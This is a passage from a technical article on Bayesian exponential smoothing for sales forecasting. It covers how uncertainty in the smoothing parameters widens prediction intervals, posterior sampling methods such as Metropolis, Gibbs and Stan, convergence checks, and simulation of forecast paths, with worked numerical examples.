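The centre term is close to zero if the last few errors have cancelled out, because all plausible values of α then imply nearly the same level. It is larger if the errors have all been positive, because a high α then implies a much higher level than a low one. Averaged over possible histories, the square of the sum is σ²/(α(2−α)), or 196 in the example. Multiplying this by the posterior variance of α, 0.01, gives about 2, which brings the total forecast variance to 212. The interval for week twelve is about 3 per cent wider than the plug-in interval.

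With a flat prior and a reasonably long series of $n$ observations, the posterior standard deviation of α is close to $\sqrt{\alpha(2-\alpha)/n}$, a standard large-sample result for this model. At α = 0.3, a standard deviation of 0.1 thus corresponds to about 51 observations. *Augmented Dynamic Adaptive Model*, R-universe's documentation of a forecasting package for R, fits a seasonal model to 132 months of airline passenger numbers and estimates α at 0.76 with a standard error of 0.09. Even with eleven years of data, the 95 per cent range is 0.57 to 0.94. The large-sample formula gives a standard deviation of 0.084, although the airline model also has a trend and a seasonal component.

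Putting that standard deviation into both terms gives the extra variance due to α:

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big[1 + (h-1)\,\alpha(2-\alpha)\big].$$

One week ahead, the extra variance is σ²/n for any α, the same amount that an unknown constant level adds. The table gives the extra variance as a percentage of the plug-in variance for α = 0.3, with σ known.

| Observations | 1 week ahead | 4 weeks | 12 weeks | 24 weeks |
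|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.0% | 10.0% | 16.6% | 20.7% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 4.0% | 6.6% | 8.3% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 3.3% | 4.1% |
| 200 | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.7% | 2.1% |

The width of an interval rises by about half these percentages. The row for 20 observations is rough because the posterior of α is then wide and rarely normal in shape. Doubling the sample halves the percentage at any fixed horizon, but a longer horizon raises it. As $h$ grows, the percentage approaches (2−α)/(αn), which is 5.7/n for α = 0.3 and 19/n for α = 0.1. Long-range forecasts are therefore worse affected when the level moves slowly, because the plug-in variance hardly grows and small errors in α make a large proportional difference.

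Snyder and colleagues also tried a correction that takes less computation than their Bayesian simulation. They approximated the series as a linear function of the smoothing parameters and the innovations near the estimates, which gives a variance with one part for future innovations and another for the error in the smoothing parameters. For simple smoothing, this includes the centre term but evaluates the noise term at the estimate of α, so in the twelve-week example it would add the 2 from the centre term and miss the 11 from the noise term.

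### The trend

The forecast mean in the trend model is $\ell_n + h b_n$, so the centre term becomes

$$\mathrm{Var}(\ell_n) + 2h\,\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_n,b_n) + h^2\,\mathrm{Var}(b_n).$$

If the posterior standard deviation of the current growth rate is 0.5 units a week, uncertainty about that rate adds 0.25 to the forecast variance one week ahead, 36 at twelve weeks and 144 at twenty-four. With σ = 10, the contribution at twenty-four weeks is larger than the variance of a single week's innovation, which is 100.

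When α = β = 0, the model is a straight line plus noise, and ordinary regression gives the exact forecast variance. With 20 observations, uncertainty about the line adds 0.22σ² one week ahead and 0.75σ² twelve weeks ahead, while the plug-in variance, which treats the line as known, stays at σ². With 100 observations, uncertainty about the line adds 0.055σ² twelve weeks ahead. Forecasters who fit a trend to a short series and treat the slope as known will therefore get intervals that are too narrow at long horizons, and much more so than if they fit only a level.

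When β is positive, uncertainty about it also raises the noise term. With α = 0.3 (standard deviation 0.1), β = 0.05 (standard deviation 0.04) and no correlation between them, the noise term rises from 5.2σ² to 6.2σ² at twelve weeks and from 22.2σ² to 29.3σ² at twenty-four weeks.

A β estimated at or near zero causes a different problem. Because β cannot be negative, almost all the uncertainty lies above the estimate. In the airline example the estimate is 0.0004 and the standard error is 0.019. Suppose an additive trend model had these values, and the posterior of β were the right-hand half of a normal curve with that standard error. The posterior mean would then be 0.015. At twelve months the noise term would be 9.1σ², against a plug-in variance of 7.3σ². β would account for nearly all of the difference, because the plug-in forecast treats the growth rate as practically fixed while the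 posterior allows it to drift.

### The innovation variance and the degrees-of-freedom correction

The maximum likelihood estimate of σ² is the average squared one-step error. It is too small on average because fitting chooses the other unknowns to make those errors small. If the smoothing parameters are known and the model has $k$ separately identifiable starting states, the sum of squared errors over n observations has expected value (n−k)σ², not nσ². Each starting state therefore lowers the expected estimate by σ²/n, even when it has almost no effect on the forecast. With α = 0.3 and 20 observations, uncertainty about the starting level adds less than a millionth of σ² to the forecast variance, but fitting that level lowers the expected estimate of σ² by 5 per cent.

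The usual remedy is to divide by the degrees of freedom, the number of observations minus the number of estimated parameters. Boyd and Tomé subtract one because they estimate only the starting level. *Probabilistic forecasting via post-processing prediction errors* (Zaborowski, Lipiecki and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar correction in the established procedures of widely used open-source software, which correct the residual variance for the degrees of freedom, use the model's formula to scale it up with the horizon, and assume normal errors.

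This correction removes most of the bias in the estimate, but the interval keeps the normal curve's thin tails. With 10 degrees of freedom, a 95 per cent interval from the t distribution is 14 per cent wider than a normal interval with the same corrected variance, and a 99 per cent interval is 23 per cent wider. With 50 degrees of freedom, they are 2.5 and 4 per cent wider. The correction therefore works least well when a planner has few data and wants protection against rare outcomes. It also leaves out the centre term and the extra growth with the horizon that comes from not knowing α and β.

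The variance alone does not show the full effect of an unknown parameter on the forecast. In a normal model with unknown mean and variance, Chaudhuri and colleagues find that the term for the unknown variance is zero whichever unknown they take first, because the forecast mean does not depend on it. Uncertainty about σ still affects the average of σ² and the shape of the forecast distribution. They also note that an interval computed from the predictive variance relies on approximate normality, while one taken directly from simulated values uses only probabilities.

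### Seasonal models

Ord and colleagues count 17 unknowns besides σ in the Holt-Winters model for monthly data. One is redundant, because raising the starting level and lowering all twelve seasonal values by the same amount leaves every forecast unchanged. With three years of data, the 16 free parameters leave about 20 degrees of freedom from 36 observations. The average squared error is then about 56 per cent of σ², which makes an uncorrected plug-in interval about 25 per cent too narrow, even before allowing for uncertainty in the other unknowns. With two years of data, 8 of 24 degrees of freedom remain, and the average squared error is only about a third of σ².

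Errors in the seasonal starting values also fade far more slowly than an error in the starting level, because the model updates each month's value only once a year. With a smoothing parameter of 0.1, an error in the starting level falls to about 2 per cent of its original size after 36 months. With γ = 0.1 and a constant level, an error in January's starting value is still 73 per cent of its original size after three Januaries. Uncertainty about that starting value then adds 0.22σ² to the variance of the next January forecast, or a third of σ² if γ = 0. In a three-year monthly series, each seasonal starting value is in effect estimated from only three observations, so priors that pull the seasonal values together help most here.

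### Totals over several periods

A shop that reorders every twelve weeks needs the distribution of total sales over those weeks. All twelve weekly forecasts share the same error in the current level, so that error is multiplied by 12 in the total and its variance by 144. If the level is constant and known, the total has variance 12σ². Estimating the level from 20 weeks of data adds 144σ²/20 = 7.2σ², an increase of 60 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a single week.

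*On the Calculation of Safety Stocks when Demand is Forecasted* (Prak, Teunter and Syntetos, 2017) shows that common inventory methods wrongly treat forecast errors in different periods as independent. Many planners estimate the variance of the one-period forecast error and multiply it by the number of periods until delivery. If the forecast is an average of the last 12 periods and delivery takes 6, the correct safety stock (the reserve held against forecast error) is 18 per cent higher than this method gives. The paper finds that traditional methods can set safety stocks up to 30 per cent too low.

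If demand has a constant level but exponential smoothing uses a fixed positive α, the variance of the estimated level converges to ασ²/(2−α), where σ² is the variance of the demand noise. With α = 0.1, this limit equals the variance of a 19-period average, however long the history. A posterior distribution for α would concentrate near zero as such data accumulated, so the estimated level's contribution to the forecast variance would keep shrinking.

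If the level does move, future innovations account for more of the total. Boyd and Tomé give the known-parameter variance of a total over $h$ periods as

$$\sigma^2 h\Big[1+\alpha(h-1)+\tfrac16\alpha^2(h-1)(2h-1)\Big].$$

For α = 0.3, the forecast variance of the total over twelve weeks is 97σ². With a posterior standard deviation of 0.1 for α, it is about 105σ².

### When the posterior predictive interval is narrower

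The Bayesian interval is not always the wider one. The comparison so far assumed that the posterior is centred on the maximum likelihood estimate. At long horizons the noise term depends mainly on the posterior average of α², so the Bayesian interval is narrower if the posterior mean is far enough below the estimate. For example, if the estimate is 0.47 and the posterior standard deviation is 0.15, a posterior mean below 0.445 makes the posterior average of α² smaller than the square of the estimate.

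Priors often have this effect in short series. Smyl and colleagues note that maximum likelihood estimates vary a lot in small samples and that a prior stabilises them. Pritularga, Svetunkov and Kourentzes, in *Shrinkage Estimator for Exponential Smoothing Models*, found that short samples often produce needlessly large smoothing parameters. They add a penalty for large values to the squared errors and choose its strength by how well the model forecasts held-out observations. Their method gives a single estimate, not a posterior distribution, but for a given σ, penalising α² gives the same estimate as the posterior mode under a normal prior centred at zero.

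In one series of 30 observations, the penalty lowered α from 0.47 to 0.19. With σ unchanged, this reduces the twelve-step variance in the simple smoothing formula from 3.4σ² to 1.4σ². A posterior with mean 0.19 and standard deviation 0.15 would give about 1.7σ², including the centre term, and its interval would still be 29 per cent narrower than the maximum likelihood plug-in interval.

A flat prior can have the same effect at the upper end of the permitted range. If the estimate of α is 1, every other permitted value is smaller, so the posterior mean must be below 1. With a posterior mean of 0.85 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the twelve-step variance is 9.1σ² instead of 12σ².

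A narrower interval is an improvement only if the plug-in interval was too wide, and Pritularga and colleagues show that this happens. With 63 simulated observations, the formula variance at the maximum likelihood estimates was well above the actual variance of the seven-step forecast errors for several misspecified models, including one with an unneeded trend. With penalised estimates, the formula variance was close to the actual variance on average, except in badly misspecified models, where it was too small. They also compared intervals on 86 monthly series of hospital emergency admissions, each with 36 observations, using the interval score. This score is the width of the interval plus a penalty for outcomes that fall outside it, so lower is better. At the 95 per cent level, the penalised intervals scored about 10 per cent lower than the maximum likelihood ones.

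## Drawing parameters and starting states from the posterior

The variance calculations above took the posterior mean and standard deviation of α and β as given. A forecaster has to estimate the posterior from the series, usually with a few thousand draws, so the accuracy of the intervals depends on how well the algorithm samples the posterior.

### Why the posterior has no formula

Each week of the recursion adds another power of α, so after 50 weeks the sum of squared innovations is a polynomial of degree 98 in α. The likelihood puts this polynomial in an exponent, and turning the result into a probability distribution requires integrating it over all permitted values. Smyl and colleagues call this integral intractable in general.

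In simple smoothing, only α causes the trouble. For a fixed α, every innovation is a linear function of the starting level,

$$e_t = c_t - (1-\alpha)^{t-1}\,\ell_0,$$

where $c_t$ is the innovation that the recursion produces from a starting level of zero. Estimating $\ell_0$ is then a regression with one coefficient. With flat priors on $\ell_0$ and log σ, both integrate out exactly, which leaves

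$$p(\alpha\mid y)\;\propto\; p(\alpha)\,\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{n}(1-\alpha)^{2(t-1)}\Big]^{-1/2} S(\alpha)^{-(n-1)/2}.$$

Here $S(\alpha)$ is the smallest sum of squared innovations that any starting level gives for that α. The table gives the result for the shop's four weeks of sales (104, 98, 106 and 101) and a flat prior on α, which has density 1 everywhere.

| α | Best starting level | S(α) | Posterior density of α |
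|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 102.3 | 36.8 | 1.39 |
| 0.2 | 102.3 | 45.3 | 1.33 |
| 0.4 | 102.4 | 56.8 | 1.16 |
| 0.6 | 102.6 | 72.6 | 0.92 |
| 0.8 | 103.1 | 94.6 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 104.0 | 125.0 | 0.44 |

Four weeks of data lower the mean of α only from 0.5 to 0.41, and its density is highest at the edge of the permitted range.

A computer can evaluate this curve at a thousand points almost instantly. But a trend and a season each add a dimension, and the regression trick requires additive states and normal errors of constant variance. The local and global trend model of Smyl and colleagues meets neither condition. Its errors follow a t distribution and their spread grows with the level of the series, and its trend can take any shape between linear and exponential. It has ten unknowns for a yearly series and twenty for a monthly one, so its users need a general sampling method.

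### One Metropolis step

The Metropolis algorithm builds a chain of parameter sets, each of which is either a random change to the previous set or a copy of it. It needs only the ratio of two posterior densities, in which the intractable integral cancels. Suppose the chain for the shop is at α = 0.2, $\ell_0$ = 100 and σ = 4, with the same flat priors as before.

1. The algorithm moves α to a scale without limits, because a random step from 0.2 could otherwise land below 0. It uses $z = \log(\alpha/(1-\alpha))$, which is −1.39 for α = 0.2. For the same reason it works with log σ.
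2. It adds a normal random number to each unknown. If $z$ rises by 0.98, $\ell_0$ falls by 2 and log σ rises by 0.22, the proposal is α = 0.4, $\ell_0$ = 98 and σ = 5.
3. It runs the recursion with the proposed values. The innovations are 6, −2.4, 6.56 and −1.06, and their squares sum to 85.9. The sum for the current values is 57.2.
4. It compares the two posterior densities. The proposal's likelihood is 0.44 times the current one. The change of scale contributes a factor α(1−α), which is 0.24 for the proposal and 0.16 for the current value. The ratio of the densities is therefore 0.44 × 1.5 = 0.66.
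5. It draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below 0.66, the chain moves to the proposal. Otherwise the chain stays where it is and records the old values a second time.

The sampler always accepts a proposal with a ratio above 1. Over many repetitions, the share of time the chain spends in any region approaches that region's posterior probability. Each accepted set of parameters and starting states also has its own current level, here 101.6, which the recursion has already computed.

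The factor α(1−α) is easy to forget when writing such a program. Without it, the algorithm in effect uses a prior that is flat in $z$ and has infinite mass near α = 0. The likelihood does not vanish there, so the posterior is improper and the chain drifts towards zero.

The size of the random steps matters too. Tiny steps are nearly always accepted but barely move the chain, and large ones are nearly always rejected. Either way, successive draws resemble each other, so a thousand of them carry less information than a thousand independent draws.

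### Independent draws without a Markov chain

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) algorithms, such as Metropolis, produce each draw from the previous one. The additive models can be sampled without MCMC because of their regression structure.

Forbes and colleagues used Monte Carlo composition, which draws some unknowns from their own posterior and the rest from their distribution given the first. For simple smoothing, this could start with a draw of α from the curve in the table, say 0.4. Given α, σ² is distributed as $S(\alpha)$ divided by a chi-squared variable with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. If that variable is 2.4, then σ² = 56.8/2.4 = 23.7 and σ = 4.9. The starting level is then drawn from a normal distribution with mean 102.4 and standard deviation 3.9. Each draw is independent of the last, so there is no chain that could fail to converge. Forbes and colleagues applied their method to demand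 for car parts and reported that it ran very quickly on the computers of 2000.

With several smoothing parameters, the first step becomes the difficult one. Bermúdez, Segura and Vercher solved it for the additive Holt-Winters model with acceptance sampling, and Corberán Vallet (2009) describes the method in full in *Un análisis bayesiano de modelos multivariantes de suavizado exponencial*. The whole series is a linear regression on the starting states, of which monthly data have 13 after a restriction removes the redundant one. An innovation from $j$ months earlier enters the error term with weight α + βj, plus γ if $j$ is a whole number of years. For fixed smoothing parameters, integrating out σ and the starting states as before leaves a density over α, β* = β/α and γ, each between 0 and 1.

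The sampler divides each side of the cube into four, which gives 64 blocks, and finds the highest density in each. It then picks a block with probability proportional to that maximum, draws a point uniformly inside it, and keeps the point with probability equal to the density there divided by the block's maximum. The kept points are independent draws from the posterior. In the one-parameter shop example, the sampler would keep about 90 per cent of the points with four blocks, against 72 per cent with a single block. The gain is much larger for long series, where the posterior fills only a small part of the cube. The method relies on finding the true maximum in each block, since a value that is too low produces too few draws near the peak.

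Acceptance sampling works less well as the number of smoothing parameters grows. Corberán Vallet's thesis covers forecasting several related series together, each with its own three parameters. Three series have nine parameters, and dividing each parameter's range into four would give 262,144 blocks. Corberán Vallet uses an MCMC method for that model, and acceptance sampling for the special case in which all series share the same smoothing parameters.

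*A new Bayesian formulation for Holt's exponential smoothing* (Andrawis and Atiya, 2009) avoids random draws for the trend model by reducing the forecast to a two-dimensional integral and evaluating it numerically.

### Hamiltonian sampling in Stan

Smyl and colleagues fitted their model with Stan, a programming language in which the user writes down the likelihood and the priors and the software does the sampling. Stan uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a form of MCMC described in *Bayesian Modal Regression for Forecast Combinations* (2025). It computes the logarithm of the posterior density and its gradient, which gives the direction in which the density rises fastest and how steeply. It then treats the current parameter set as a particle on a landscape where higher density means lower ground. Stan gives the particle a random push and follows its path in small steps, using the gradient to steer.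 The end point can be far from the start and still have a high density, whereas a random jump of the same length would usually land at implausible parameter values.

Hamiltonian sampling normally requires the user to choose the size and number of steps in each path. The No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS) instead adapts the step size during warm-up and extends each path until it begins to turn back on itself. statsmodels' *Fast Bayesian estimation of SARIMAX models* notes that Hamiltonian sampling is much faster than random-walk Metropolis in problems with many unknowns, but needs the gradient.

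For exponential smoothing, each gradient requires a forward and a backward pass through the recursion. *Bayesian Exponential Smoothing Models with Trend Modifications* (Smyl, Bergmeir and colleagues, 2025), the manual for the R package Rlgt, describes settings that allow paths of up to 4,095 steps per draw. Most paths are much shorter, but a Metropolis draw always takes only one forward pass.

Having a single source of error reduces the computation needed. For models with several sources of error, such as those in *Efficient Bayesian Estimation of Dynamic Structural Equation Models via State Space Marginalization* (2026), a sampler must also draw every state in every period or run a Kalman filter.

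### A Gibbs sampler for the local and global trend

*Fast Gibbs sampling for the local and global trend Bayesian exponential smoothing* (Long, Bergmeir and colleagues, 2024) describes a sampler written specifically for this family of models. Gibbs sampling is a form of MCMC that updates one unknown, or one group of unknowns, at a time by drawing it from its distribution given the current values of the others. It works best when these conditional distributions are standard, but the t-distributed errors at first prevent this.

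The remedy is to write the t distribution as a normal distribution with a random variance. Each period gets an extra unknown, a multiplier for its error variance, and given the multipliers all the errors are normal. Each multiplier has a standard conditional distribution, so drawing it takes little computation. The multipliers also show how the model handles outliers. With 4 degrees of freedom, a week whose innovation is three times the error scale gets on average about 30 per cent of the weight of a week with zero innovation.

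Given the multipliers, the coefficients of both trends and the starting trend have normal distributions, and the overall error variance has an inverse-gamma distribution. (The printed formulas for the normal means divide by the conditional variance, whereas the derivation in the paper's appendix requires multiplying by it.)

The smoothing parameters have no standard conditional distribution, because of the polynomials in α. Long and colleagues update α, β* and the seasonal weight together in a Metropolis step, on the same transformed scale as in the shop example. They use gradients to direct the proposals and tune the step size to accept about 50 to 60 per cent of them. The gradient for the seasonal weight is slow to compute, so they set it to zero. This makes the proposals less efficient but does not bias the draws, because the acceptance step corrects for any proposal. They also average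 over the variance multipliers in this step, which weakens the dependence between successive draws.

The sampler draws the degrees of freedom, the power in the global trend and the two parameters that govern how errors grow by evaluating the density on a grid of candidate values and picking one with probability proportional to its density. The draws can therefore only take values on the grid. Smyl and colleagues tried this for the degrees of freedom and the trend power in an earlier version and found little effect on forecasts.

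Long and colleagues also changed the model to make it easier to sample. In the original, the error scale depends on the forecast, so changing a trend coefficient also changes the error scale. They made the error scale depend on the level instead. Part of the speed gain therefore comes from the model rather than the sampler.

### Priors and the permitted region

For models with a trend and a season, Smyl and colleagues give the traditional limits on the smoothing parameters as 0 < α < 1, 0 < β < α and 0 < γ < 1 − α. NumPyro's *Example*, a short Holt-Winters program in the Python library's documentation, keeps γ within its limits by drawing a number between 0 and 1 and multiplying it by 1 − α.

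For the trend model, the wider region in which old observations still lose their influence is 0 < α < 2 and 0 < β < 4 − 2α, which has eight times the area of the traditional region. Smyl and colleagues did not study the region for their own model theoretically. They kept all smoothing parameters between 0 and 1 because this matched common practice and gave good forecasts. If α = 1.2 would describe a series best, this restriction concentrates the posterior just below 1, and its narrow spread overstates how precisely α is known.

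Within the region, most programs use a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to $\alpha^{a-1}(1-\alpha)^{b-1}$. NumPyro's program sets $a = b = 1$, which is flat. Long and colleagues use $a = 1$ and $b = ½$, which gives α a 32 per cent chance of exceeding 0.9 and only a 5 per cent chance of being below 0.1. They chose this prior because small changes in α affect the model more when α is close to 1. In simple smoothing, however, the large-sample standard deviation of α, $\sqrt{\alpha(2-\alpha)/n}$, shrinks to zero as α approaches 0, so the data distinguish neighbouring values best near 0. Their reasoning therefore seems to support a prior with more weight near 0. For the shop's four weeks, their prior raises the posterior mean of α from 0.41 to 0.55. With fifty observations or more, the difference would usually be small.

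A flat prior on α and β* is not flat on α and β. If α and β* are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, β = αβ* has a 33 per cent chance of being below 0.1, compared with 19 per cent under a prior that is uniform over the region 0 < β < α < 1. Since the forecast variance grows with the cube of the horizon when β is positive, the choice of prior can noticeably affect long-range intervals for short series.

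Posterior mass often concentrates at the edges of the parameter range, as it does at α = 0 in the shop example. A maximum likelihood fit would then give α = 0 and a level that never changes, while the posterior also covers nearby values. A near-zero α also makes β* hard to estimate, because the trend weight β is the product of the two. Corberán Vallet fitted the additive Holt-Winters model to five years of monthly hotel guests in three Spanish provinces. In Castellón, α was practically zero, and the draws of β* were spread over most of the range from 0 to 1. This hardly affects the forecasts, since all these values give almost the same β, but the chain may take a long time to cover such a wide range.

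The starting seasonal values need a more informative prior. In Smyl and colleagues' model, seasonal factors multiply the level, and the logarithm of each factor has a Cauchy prior, which resembles a normal distribution with very heavy tails. In one of their settings, the scale is 4, so the prior gives a 50% probability that January sales are more than 55 times the usual level or less than a fifty-fifth of it.

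Long and colleagues use a horseshoe prior instead. The logarithm of each seasonal factor is normal, with a standard deviation that is the product of two unknown scales, one shared by all seasons and one specific to that season. A small shared scale pulls all factors towards 1, which means no seasonality, while a large individual scale lets a single factor, such as that of a strong December, stay far from 1. They tested the prior by fitting seasonal models with a false cycle of four to yearly data, which have no season. The error, as a percentage of the average of forecast and outcome, was 14.99 without the false season, 15.37 with the horseshoe prior and 15.56 with a Cauchy prior of scale 1. It was 16.56 for the original Stan model with scale 4, though that model also differs in other respects. On monthly data, the horseshoe and Cauchy priors did equally well.

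Priors on other starting states have to fit the units of the data. NumPyro's program gives the starting level a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This prior is sensible for the program's artificial series, which starts near zero, but anyone who copies it to forecast sales for a shop selling 100 units a week should rescale the data first.

The local and global trend model has no prior for the starting level because it does not treat that level as an unknown. Long and colleagues set it to the first observation, divided by its seasonal factor if there is one. Their shortest yearly series has 14 observations. At that length, with α = 0.05, about half of any noise in the first value remains in the current level, and the posterior does not include the resulting uncertainty.

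### Checking the draws

MCMC draws follow the posterior only in the long run, and Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, warn that after a finite time these algorithms can behave almost arbitrarily badly. The usual safeguard is to start several chains from different places and see whether they agree. The statistic R-hat measures this. If each chain has $N$ draws, $W$ is the average variance within the chains and $B/N$ is the variance of the chain means, then

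$$\widehat R=\sqrt{\frac{\frac{N-1}{N}W+\frac{1}{N}B}{W}}.$$

Current practice is to cut each chain in half and treat the halves as separate chains, so that R-hat also detects slow drift within a chain. When all chains agree, R-hat is close to 1. For years the common threshold was 1.1, which allows the chain means to have a standard deviation of 0.46 posterior standard deviations. Vehtari and colleagues recommend running at least four chains and using a threshold of 1.01, which reduces that figure to 0.14.

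One of their experiments shows why this matters for intervals. Four chains had the right mean, but one had only a third of the proper variance and so failed to explore the tails. The traditional R-hat stayed well below 1.1 in all 1,000 repetitions. The improved version, which replaces the draws with their ranks and also compares how far the draws lie from the centre, detects the fault.

Chains can agree even when there are too few draws. The effective sample size is the number of independent draws that would give an estimate as precise as the one from the dependent draws, and Vehtari and colleagues recommend more than 400. That is enough to estimate a parameter's mean, but the limits of a 95 per cent interval depend on rare draws. The estimated 2.5 per cent point of a normal distribution has a standard error of about 0.13 standard deviations with 400 independent draws and 0.04 with 4,000.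 The tails can also mix more slowly than the centre, so Vehtari and colleagues define a separate effective sample size for them and strongly recommend checking convergence for every quantile reported.

Stan also warns about divergences. It approximates each path through the posterior with small steps, and where the posterior curves too sharply, the computed path strays far from the true one. Divergent paths tend to cluster in regions that the sampler cannot enter properly, so the draws may be missing part of the posterior. Horseshoe priors typically cause such regions, because a tiny scale confines the corresponding seasonal value to a narrow range, which gives the posterior a funnel shape. Raising the target acceptance rate makes the steps smaller and often helps. Rlgt uses a target of 90 per cent and suggests a range from 85 to 97.

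Forecasters should apply these checks to the forecasts as well as to the parameters. In the Castellón example, β* might mix poorly although every forecast quantile is stable. The opposite case, where the parameters seem to mix well but the forecast quantiles are unstable, is more dangerous. In a trend model with α = 0.3, the standard deviation of the forecast twenty-four weeks ahead is 4.7σ when β = 0.05 but 9.9σ when β = 0.13. The outer limits of the interval therefore depend heavily on a small number of draws with a large β, and the chains can have similar averages for β but differ in how often such draws occur. To check the forecasts, a forecaster can simulate a future value for every draw, keep the chains separate, and compute R-hat and the effective sample size at the 2.5 and 97.5 per cent points for each horizon. The random innovations can hide differences between chains at short horizons,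 so the simulated forecast means should be checked in the same way.

Automatic forecasting programs need convergence checks most, because nobody looks at the chains. Rlgt runs four chains of 5,000 iterations and starts again with twice as many if the average R-hat exceeds 1.006. Even with this low threshold, a fit can pass when one parameter has converged poorly, because the test uses the average. If nineteen parameters have an R-hat of 1.00 and the twentieth has 1.10, the average is 1.005 and the fit passes. Smyl and colleagues repeated their analysis seven times. The forecasts differed between runs by 0.35 per cent on average, but the largest difference was 90 per cent, which they attribute to series with values near zero. Interval limits depend on fewer draws than point forecasts do, so they will vary more.

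### Computing cost and software

Both papers on the local and global trend model report run times on the M3 data, 3,003 forecasting-competition series that many researchers use for comparisons. The table gives average seconds per series for the 645 yearly series, which have 14 to 41 observations for fitting. Long and colleagues timed only the first 100 series of each category, on a single processor core.

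| Model and method | Smyl and colleagues | Long and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Linear trend, maximum likelihood | 0.01 | – |
| Linear trend, Stan | 14.33 | – |
| Local and global trend, Stan | 50.40 | 60.03 |
| Local and global trend, Gibbs, constant error variance | 3.79 | 3.79 |
| Local and global trend, Gibbs, changing error variance | – | 4.63 |

Even for the ordinary linear trend, sampling with Stan takes more than a thousand times as long as maximum likelihood. The Gibbs sampler is about an order of magnitude faster than Stan. The difference is largest for quarterly data, where Long and colleagues report 10.7 seconds, compared with 374 for Stan. At their average times, fitting all 3,003 series on one core would take almost seven days with Stan and a little over nine hours with the Gibbs sampler. These speeds are acceptable for a few hundred important products, but not for a retailer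 with a million.

These figures measure the time for a complete run, not the time needed to obtain a given amount of information. *Efficient Bayesian Estimation of Dynamic Structural Equation Models via State Space Marginalization* compares its samplers by effective sample size per unit of time. This is fairer because a fast sampler with strongly dependent draws may need many more draws to provide the same information. For the additive models with normal errors, acceptance sampling would do well on that measure because every draw it keeps is independent.

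Faster approximations to MCMC tend to misestimate posterior uncertainty, which prediction intervals depend on. *Going NUTS with ADVI* (2026) compared methods on Prophet, Facebook's forecasting model. Variational inference, which replaces the posterior with the closest member of a simpler family, gave forecasts of similar accuracy to MCMC in far less time, but one version understated the posterior uncertainty and the other overstated it.

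For exponential smoothing, the R package Rlgt offers both Stan and the Gibbs sampler. R Observatory's page of statistics on the package, *Bayesian Exponential Smoothing Models with Trend Modifications*, still listed version 0.2-3, from April 2025, as the current release in October 2026. The manual gives Gibbs as the default method in the function's definition but Stan in the description of its arguments, so users should set the method explicitly. The Gibbs function for fitting many series at once draws 20,000 samples with a burn-in of 10,000.

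Python users have several starting points. PyData Berlin's *PyData & Scientific Libraries Stack* (2025) announced a tutorial on a new state space module in PyMC, a general library for Bayesian modelling, and named exponential smoothing as a special case. polars_ts' *Bayesian ets* documents a ready-made class with adjustable priors for the smoothing parameters and starting states. NumPyro's program uses NUTS and is short enough to adapt. juanitorduz goes through it line by line in *Notes on Exponential Smoothing with NumPyro* and adds a damped trend. The NumPyro program runs a single chain of 1,000 draws after 1,000 warm-up steps by default, so anyone who wants to use its intervals should first increase the number of chains to four.

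## Turning posterior draws into forecast paths and intervals

An MCMC sampler produces a table in which each row is one posterior draw of the smoothing parameters, starting states and σ. To get a forecast distribution, the forecaster simulates future values from each row and pools the results.

### The algorithm

For simple exponential smoothing and forecasts up to $H$ periods ahead, the steps are:

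1. Take one posterior draw (α, $\ell_0$, σ).
2. Run the recursion through the observed series with these values to get the latest level, $\ell_n$.
3. Draw a standard normal number and multiply it by this draw's σ. The result is a future innovation, $e_{n+1}$.
4. Compute the simulated observation $y_{n+1} = \ell_n + e_{n+1}$ and feed it back into the level, $\ell_{n+1} = \ell_n + \alpha e_{n+1}$.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until period $n+H$, and store the whole path.
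6. Repeat steps 1 to 5 for every posterior draw.
7. At each horizon, sort the simulated values and read off the quantiles.

If the model has a trend or a season, step 4 also updates those states, using the same innovation. A program can skip step 2 if the sampler has already stored the states. For example, *Methods of Estimations and Predictions*, from the documentation of the Python forecasting package Orbit, shows 400 draws that each include a level for all 391 periods.

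The steps need no formula for the distribution at a distant horizon. *Scenario Analysis with Multivariate Bayesian Machine Learning Models* (2025) explains that the joint distribution of several future values is the product of one-step-ahead distributions, each conditional on the values before it. A chain of one-step simulations is therefore a draw from the joint distribution, as long as each simulated value affects the next step. Repeating this for every row averages over the posterior, as the definition of the posterior predictive distribution requires.

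Each path has to use the same joint posterior draw from beginning to end, with new innovations at each step. *ViBR-WM* (2026), a method for predicting how a physical system changes in response to actions, follows this rule. An error in a parameter recurs in every period, whereas innovations partly cancel out. If the growth rate has a posterior standard deviation of 0.5 units a week, this uncertainty adds 144 to the forecast variance twenty-four weeks ahead, but it would add only 6 if the program drew a new growth rate every week.

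Using a different error distribution changes only step 3. Smyl and colleagues draw innovations from a t distribution and keep all simulated levels and observations above 0.001 because their model requires positive values. *Prediction Distributions and Intervals* also mentions resampling past innovations, which avoids assuming a distribution. In a Bayesian version, the resampling for each draw would use that draw's innovations from step 2.

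The draws in step 1 can also come from an approximation. Snyder and colleagues drew σ² from an inverse-gamma distribution and the smoothing parameters from a normal distribution around their estimates, and set any negative smoothing parameter to zero. If the estimate is 0.1 with a standard error of 0.1, 16 per cent of the draws are exactly zero. A sampler that works on a transformed scale avoids these artificial zeros.

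### Two paths by hand

Suppose a shop sold 102, 98, 105, 110 and 107 units in the last five weeks. Draw A from the posterior has α = 0.2, a starting level of 100 and σ = 5. Draw B has α = 0.6, a starting level of 101 and σ = 4. The table shows step 2 for both.

| Week | Sales | Error, draw A | Level, draw A | Error, draw B | Level, draw B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102 | 2.00 | 100.40 | 1.00 | 101.60 |
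| 2 | 98 | −2.40 | 99.92 | −3.60 | 99.44 |
| 3 | 105 | 5.08 | 100.94 | 5.56 | 102.78 |
| 4 | 110 | 9.06 | 102.75 | 7.22 | 107.11 |
| 5 | 107 | 4.25 | 103.60 | −0.11 | 107.04 |

The current level differs by 3.44 units between the two draws because sales rose in weeks 3 and 4, and the level adjusts faster with the higher α.

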